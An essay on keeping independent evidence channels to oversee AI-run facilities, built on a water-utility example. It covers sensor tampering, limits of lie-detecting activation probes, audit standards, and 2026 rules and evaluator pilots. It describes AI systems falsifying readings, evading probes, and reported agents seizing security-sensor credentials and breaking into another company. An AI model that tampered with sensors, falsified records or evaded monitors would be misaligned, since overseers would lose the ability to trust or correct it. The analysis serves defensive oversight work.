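If no efficient test exists, studying the model's internals will not help any more than training a reporter, because understanding the model would not create such a test. This is a worst case, which ARC studies because it wants methods that work for any model. There is more hope of detecting tampering when a system follows a deliberate plan, as the agents in July did, because the system has to represent at least some of what it is doing.

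### Making tampering harder than the task

ARC proposes hardening sensors until tampering with them is harder than doing the task. The inspector would then not have to look inside the model to tell whether it did the task or tampered with the sensors.

Suppose the utility's system considers plans at random and picks any that it predicts will make the gauge read "full". One plan in 10,000 fills the reserve, and one in 1,000 leaves it empty but fools the gauge. About 91% of the plans it might pick would involve tampering. If the inspector adds a second gauge that needs a separate trick, only one plan in a million fools both, and that share falls to about 1%.

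A capable system, though, could search specifically for plans that get around both gauges instead of picking plans at random. ARC therefore considers the weaker aim of hardening sensors until no system could fool them by accident, then detecting systems that are *trying* to fool them. A system that tries may have to represent the difference between tampering and doing the task, and a probe could look for that representation. The main obstacle, in ARC's view, is that a system might also learn to propose successful plans without representing that difference.

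Many of the most worrying plans involve the AI building or hiring another agent to tamper with the sensors, so watching for that kind of delegation could help somewhat. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses in them, provided people can trust those systems.

### Activations as an inspection channel

Activations can distinguish situations that look the same in any text. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two models gave the same denial, but one was lying and the other was telling the truth. An AI inspector reading the denials could only guess which was which, while a probe on the models' activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. By the join criterion, the probe is therefore a useful addition to any number of inspectors who read only the text.

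Activations are also a controlled channel if the inspected system handles them on their way to the inspector. A system that administers its own servers could send the inspector activations recorded in an honest session. She could use remote attestation to check the server's software, or run the probe on her own copy of the model with the recorded inputs. For the second option, the company has to give her the weights, and she has to check that they belong to the model in use and that nobody has altered the inputs.

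Even with perfect access to a model's activations, a probe cannot distinguish two situations that produce the same activations. If h(s) is the model's activations in situation s, and h(s) = h(s′), then f(h(s)) = f(h(s′)) for every probe f, regardless of its size or training data. For example, the utility's system might represent "the gauge reads full" without representing whether the water is actually there. It would then report a full reserve without lying, and even the most accurate lie detector would correctly detect no lie. The same happens when the system believes a false reading that someone else supplied.

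A probe for false statements also misses deception that uses only true ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try to detect misleading but true statements, so their probes might not react if the utility's system displayed four hundred good gauges and left out twelve bad ones. The inspector would have to ask the system directly whether it had left any out.

None of these experiments trained a model to evade the detector. If the utility's owner penalised the system whenever a probe raised an alarm, training could make the system more honest, or it could change the activations so that the probe no longer detected lies. The inspector should therefore keep at least one probe out of training and hide its results from the system. She should also continue testing the water, because a sample can show that the reserve is contaminated even if nothing inside the model represents the contamination.

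## Which channels must people keep, and do current rules keep them?

A water sample is good evidence whatever the AI system believes or hides, but somebody has to collect it. Every channel of this kind costs money, so utilities and inspectors will ask how many they can give up. One answer is most of them, because a system that lies about something important has to keep its false account consistent in too many places.

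### One slip in many records

Suppose the reserve stays empty for three years while the ledger shows it full. To hide this, the system has to keep the ledger consistent with the electricity company's bills for pumping, the contractor's invoices, the fire brigade's hydrant tests, a photograph that a walker took from the hill, and whatever other people record next year. An inspector needs to find only one contradiction. The system does not hold most of these records and may have no data showing that some exist.

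This argument has some support. Hugging Face's records helped identify OpenAI's agents even though neither company had prepared for the comparison, and ARC finds it hard to imagine a rebellion that leaves no trace. The arithmetic also supports it. If the system has a 99% chance of making each of 300 outside records fit its story, and its mistakes are independent, all 300 will fit only about 5% of the time.

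But that calculation is about whether a contradiction exists, and an inspector finds only those she looks for. If she compares the ledger with five of the 300 records, she has about a 5% chance of finding one. She probably won't think to call the fire brigade, and she doesn't know about the walker.

People also explain contradictions away. Suppose ordinary mistakes make 2% of comparisons disagree. In 300 comparisons, an honest utility would show about six contradictions and the dishonest one about nine. An honest utility would show nine or more about 15% of the time, so the total wouldn't be alarming by itself, and the inspector would have to trace each contradiction to its cause. Volkswagen gave regulators innocent explanations for more than a year. In June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced a suspicious scan to a test but let the test continue.

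The 300 records may also come from far fewer than 300 independent sources. Suppose 290 of them come from companies whose billing and monitoring run on AI systems from one vendor, and those systems would all report the same false information. Only the other ten records could expose it, and the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Copies of a model might not cooperate in this way, and the experiments in which models shielded other agents do not show that they would. Even without cooperating, they might accept the same wrong figure because they miss the same errors.

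The longer a system has to maintain a false story, the more likely the story is to be exposed. If the chance of exposure is 5% each month, it is 95% over five years but only about 1% over a week. So the argument is much stronger for a system that sells the city's water for years than for one that needs to hide something for a few days.

The argument from consistency is therefore strongest for long-running falsehoods about physical things that many unrelated people record for their own reasons. Someone must still compare the records and count any unexplained contradiction against the inspected party. The inspector can estimate how far to rely on the argument by listing who holds each record and whose software keeps it. If the same party appears in most of the answers, she needs her own channels.

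### A minimal trusted base

An inspector cannot keep a second version of everything. But for the few claims that could cause serious harm if false, people would have to keep at least the following outside AI administration.

| Part | At the water utility | What the AI system could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | A gauge, a tape measure on a weighted line, a test kit | Choose the readings |
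| Keys | Signing keys that the inspector made on a computer with no network connection | Sign false readings |
| Clocks | A sealed clock inside each instrument | Put false dates on true readings |
| Communications | A separate phone line, or a courier | Change or delay results on their way |
| Storage | Paper or write-once discs in another building | Revise the past |
| People | Technicians and inspectors who can do the work by hand | Rely on nobody being able to use the rest |

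Clocks are easy to overlook. Suppose the inspector's gauge signs every reading but takes the time from the utility's network. On Wednesday, with the reserve full, the system sets the network's time forward by a day. The gauge signs a reading of "full" with Thursday's date, and the system drains the reserve overnight. The signature is valid, but the reading was taken on Wednesday. The gauge could instead keep time with its own cheap quartz clock. A clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is only about ten minutes out after a year, which is good enough for hourly readings.

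The people are the most expensive part, and their presence alone isn't enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to deliberately assign people to oversight and train them. These people also need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. If they have the responsibility without the power, they create only an illusion of human control. Manheim and Homewood (2025) similarly argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditor can tell from the logs what happened.

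For a single utility, this need not cost much. If a city of 100,000 people pays two technicians a total of $200,000 a year and spends $100,000 on instruments that last ten years, the cost is $2.10 per person per year. The cost is higher where the measurements are difficult, as the IAEA's are, or where inspectors need their own AI chips.

### Why people would let it go

In most years, the money spent on technicians' readings seems to buy nothing. Their readings almost always agree with the AI system's, and when they differ, the technician is usually wrong. Suppose technicians misread one gauge in 1,000 and the system falsifies one reading in a million. Then about 999 of every 1,000 disagreements are the technicians' mistakes. A manager who always sides with the system will nearly always be right, but will also dismiss a technician's correct reading when the system has falsified its own. Taking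 a third reading after every disagreement would avoid this, but it is tedious, and a manager cutting costs would drop it first.

Automation can also take over a channel in small steps. Suppose a technician starts photographing the gauge with an app that reads the number for her. The app then uploads the number through the utility's network, and later the AI system decides which gauges she should visit. Each step saves time. She still walks around the plant every morning, but the system now controls the channel. Manheim and Homewood warn that having a person approve what an automated process has already decided gives only a "veneer of human oversight".

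Skills also fade. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators to handle failures but takes away the daily practice that would prepare them. A technician who last tested for chlorine by hand six years ago may do the test wrong, and may assume the mistake is hers whenever her result disagrees with the screen. Regular drills help, particularly if someone plants a false reading for her to find.

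Keeping a trusted base is much easier than rebuilding one. If an AI system runs procurement and maintenance, a new gauge comes from a supplier the system chose, sits in a storeroom the system controls, and is installed on a day the system scheduled. The people who could have spotted a bad installation have retired. Whoever calibrates the gauge may have only the system's own readings to compare it with. If other utilities have also given up manual gauges, manufacturers may have stopped making them.

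People can recover some of this. Anyone can check a level gauge with a tape measure, because the length of a metre does not depend on the utility's records. A lead test is harder because it needs reagents, a reference sample and a laboratory, all from suppliers that the system does not deal with. An inspector would benefit from storing spare instruments and reference samples while she can still get them independently, much as she might keep a compiler from before AI systems wrote much code. Spares cannot replace the records, because a new gauge cannot show how much water was in the reserve last year.

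### How auditors ask a bank

Financial auditors have a rule for getting evidence without going through the company they are inspecting. To check that a company has the cash it claims, an auditor can write to its bank and ask. Auditors call this an *external confirmation*, and the international standard ISA 505 governs it. The edition from AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires the auditor to keep control of the whole exchange. She decides what to ask and whom to ask, makes sure the request is correctly addressed and the reply will come directly to her, and sends the request and any reminder herself. AUASB states that its edition conforms with the international standard.

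Each of these steps removes a chance for the client to answer in the bank's place. A client that supplies the address may also be the one that replies. *ISA (NZ) 505*, the edition issued by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), explains that an auditor facing a high risk may put more weight on evidence directly from third parties, or on corroboration from several independent sources.

The client can refuse to let the auditor write to the bank. The auditor must then ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and seek the evidence another way, according to *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW. If the refusal is unreasonable, or no other evidence is available, the auditor must also consider how this affects the audit opinion and tell those who govern the company. An inspector of an AI-run facility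 could use almost the same procedure whenever the AI system reports that a gauge is out of service.

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows what can go wrong when this evidence comes through the client's side. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion in accounts managed by trustees in Asia. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, without checking directly with a Singapore bank that supposedly held large sums. By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, which said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

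EY blamed an elaborate fraud by people in several countries, and said that even the most thorough audit might not uncover such a fraud. That defence would be fair if the banks themselves had lied, but their managements disowned the documents once they were asked. ISA 505 was already in force during those years, so a good rule was not enough.

The Wirecard case also weakens the argument from consistency, because the contradictions were public for years and Germany's financial regulator treated them as a sign that someone was attacking the company. The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In 2019, the regulator responded by banning new bets against the company's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint that named journalists at the newspaper.

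### What the law requires for AI

In late 2026, rules on AI mostly failed the same test, which is whether the inspector gets any evidence that has not passed through the inspected party.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Once the duties apply, an authority that asks for logs will receive what the system's software recorded and the company stored. The logging provisions do not require an independent party to hold a copy of the logs or a cryptographic commitment to them. Six months is also short if inspectors hope that contradictions in a false story will emerge over the years.

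The Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act asserts that such oversight works but gives no evidence and doesn't clearly define what the oversight involves.

For general-purpose models, the Act gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The experts then choose the questions and record the answers on their own machines. But the provider still supplies the model, and an expert who tests it through the provider's interface cannot tell from the answers alone whether it is the same model that customers use or that the company uses internally.

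California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, relies mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. As passed, it did not require an outside audit. It does protect employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and it lets members of the public report safety incidents, so some information can reach the state without going through the developer. These channels help when a company hides what its staff know, but less when an AI system hides things from the staff.

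ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Unlike METR in August, a court can order a company to hand over records it would prefer to withhold, but the records would still come from OpenAI's systems.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR adds that without uniform rules, evaluators face an unequal relationship with the companies they assess. The evidence an auditor gets, and how she gets it, depend on what she can negotiate.

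### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have gone further and invited outsiders to work on their premises. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, are to have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch models in training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said that many details were still open and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

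Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator drew criticism. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter saying evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money, but critics question METR's independence too because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

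OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. The company announced four agreements on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and they offer a good deal less:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they speak to |
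| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research lab Transluce, sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment. Its staff will see raw chains of thought from a handful of models and a large number of past transcripts, and can run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and supplies the devices and infrastructure they work on. Transluce says this is not employee-level access.

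Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

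Under ISA 505, the auditor chooses whom to ask and receives the answer directly. Two of Apollo's terms matter because they give OpenAI control that an audited client would not have under that standard. Apollo must choose from people OpenAI has approved, and it cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently.

The pilots come much closer to audit practice in disclosing refusals, which will at least let readers know where evidence is missing. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm a statement.

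Publication was still in dispute this autumn. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, mainly because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

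These arguments are all about what the *company* might hide. Employee-level access would help a great deal with that, but much less with an AI system that tampers with records, because employees depend on the same records. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security sensors. If they had used them to falsify the readings, an assessor with employee-level access would have seen the same false readings as everyone else.

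Some useful protections would require no additional access. OpenAI could send each assessor a daily cryptographic commitment to its store of transcripts, which would reveal no trade secrets, cost very little, and let the assessor detect any later changes. Assessors could also read transcripts on their own devices in a room where OpenAI guards the entrance and checks what leaves. Neither measure would expose an entry that was false from the start. To detect false entries, assessors would need permission to question outsiders directly, such as the cloud companies that carry OpenAI's traffic, and to have the answers sent to an address that OpenAI does not run.
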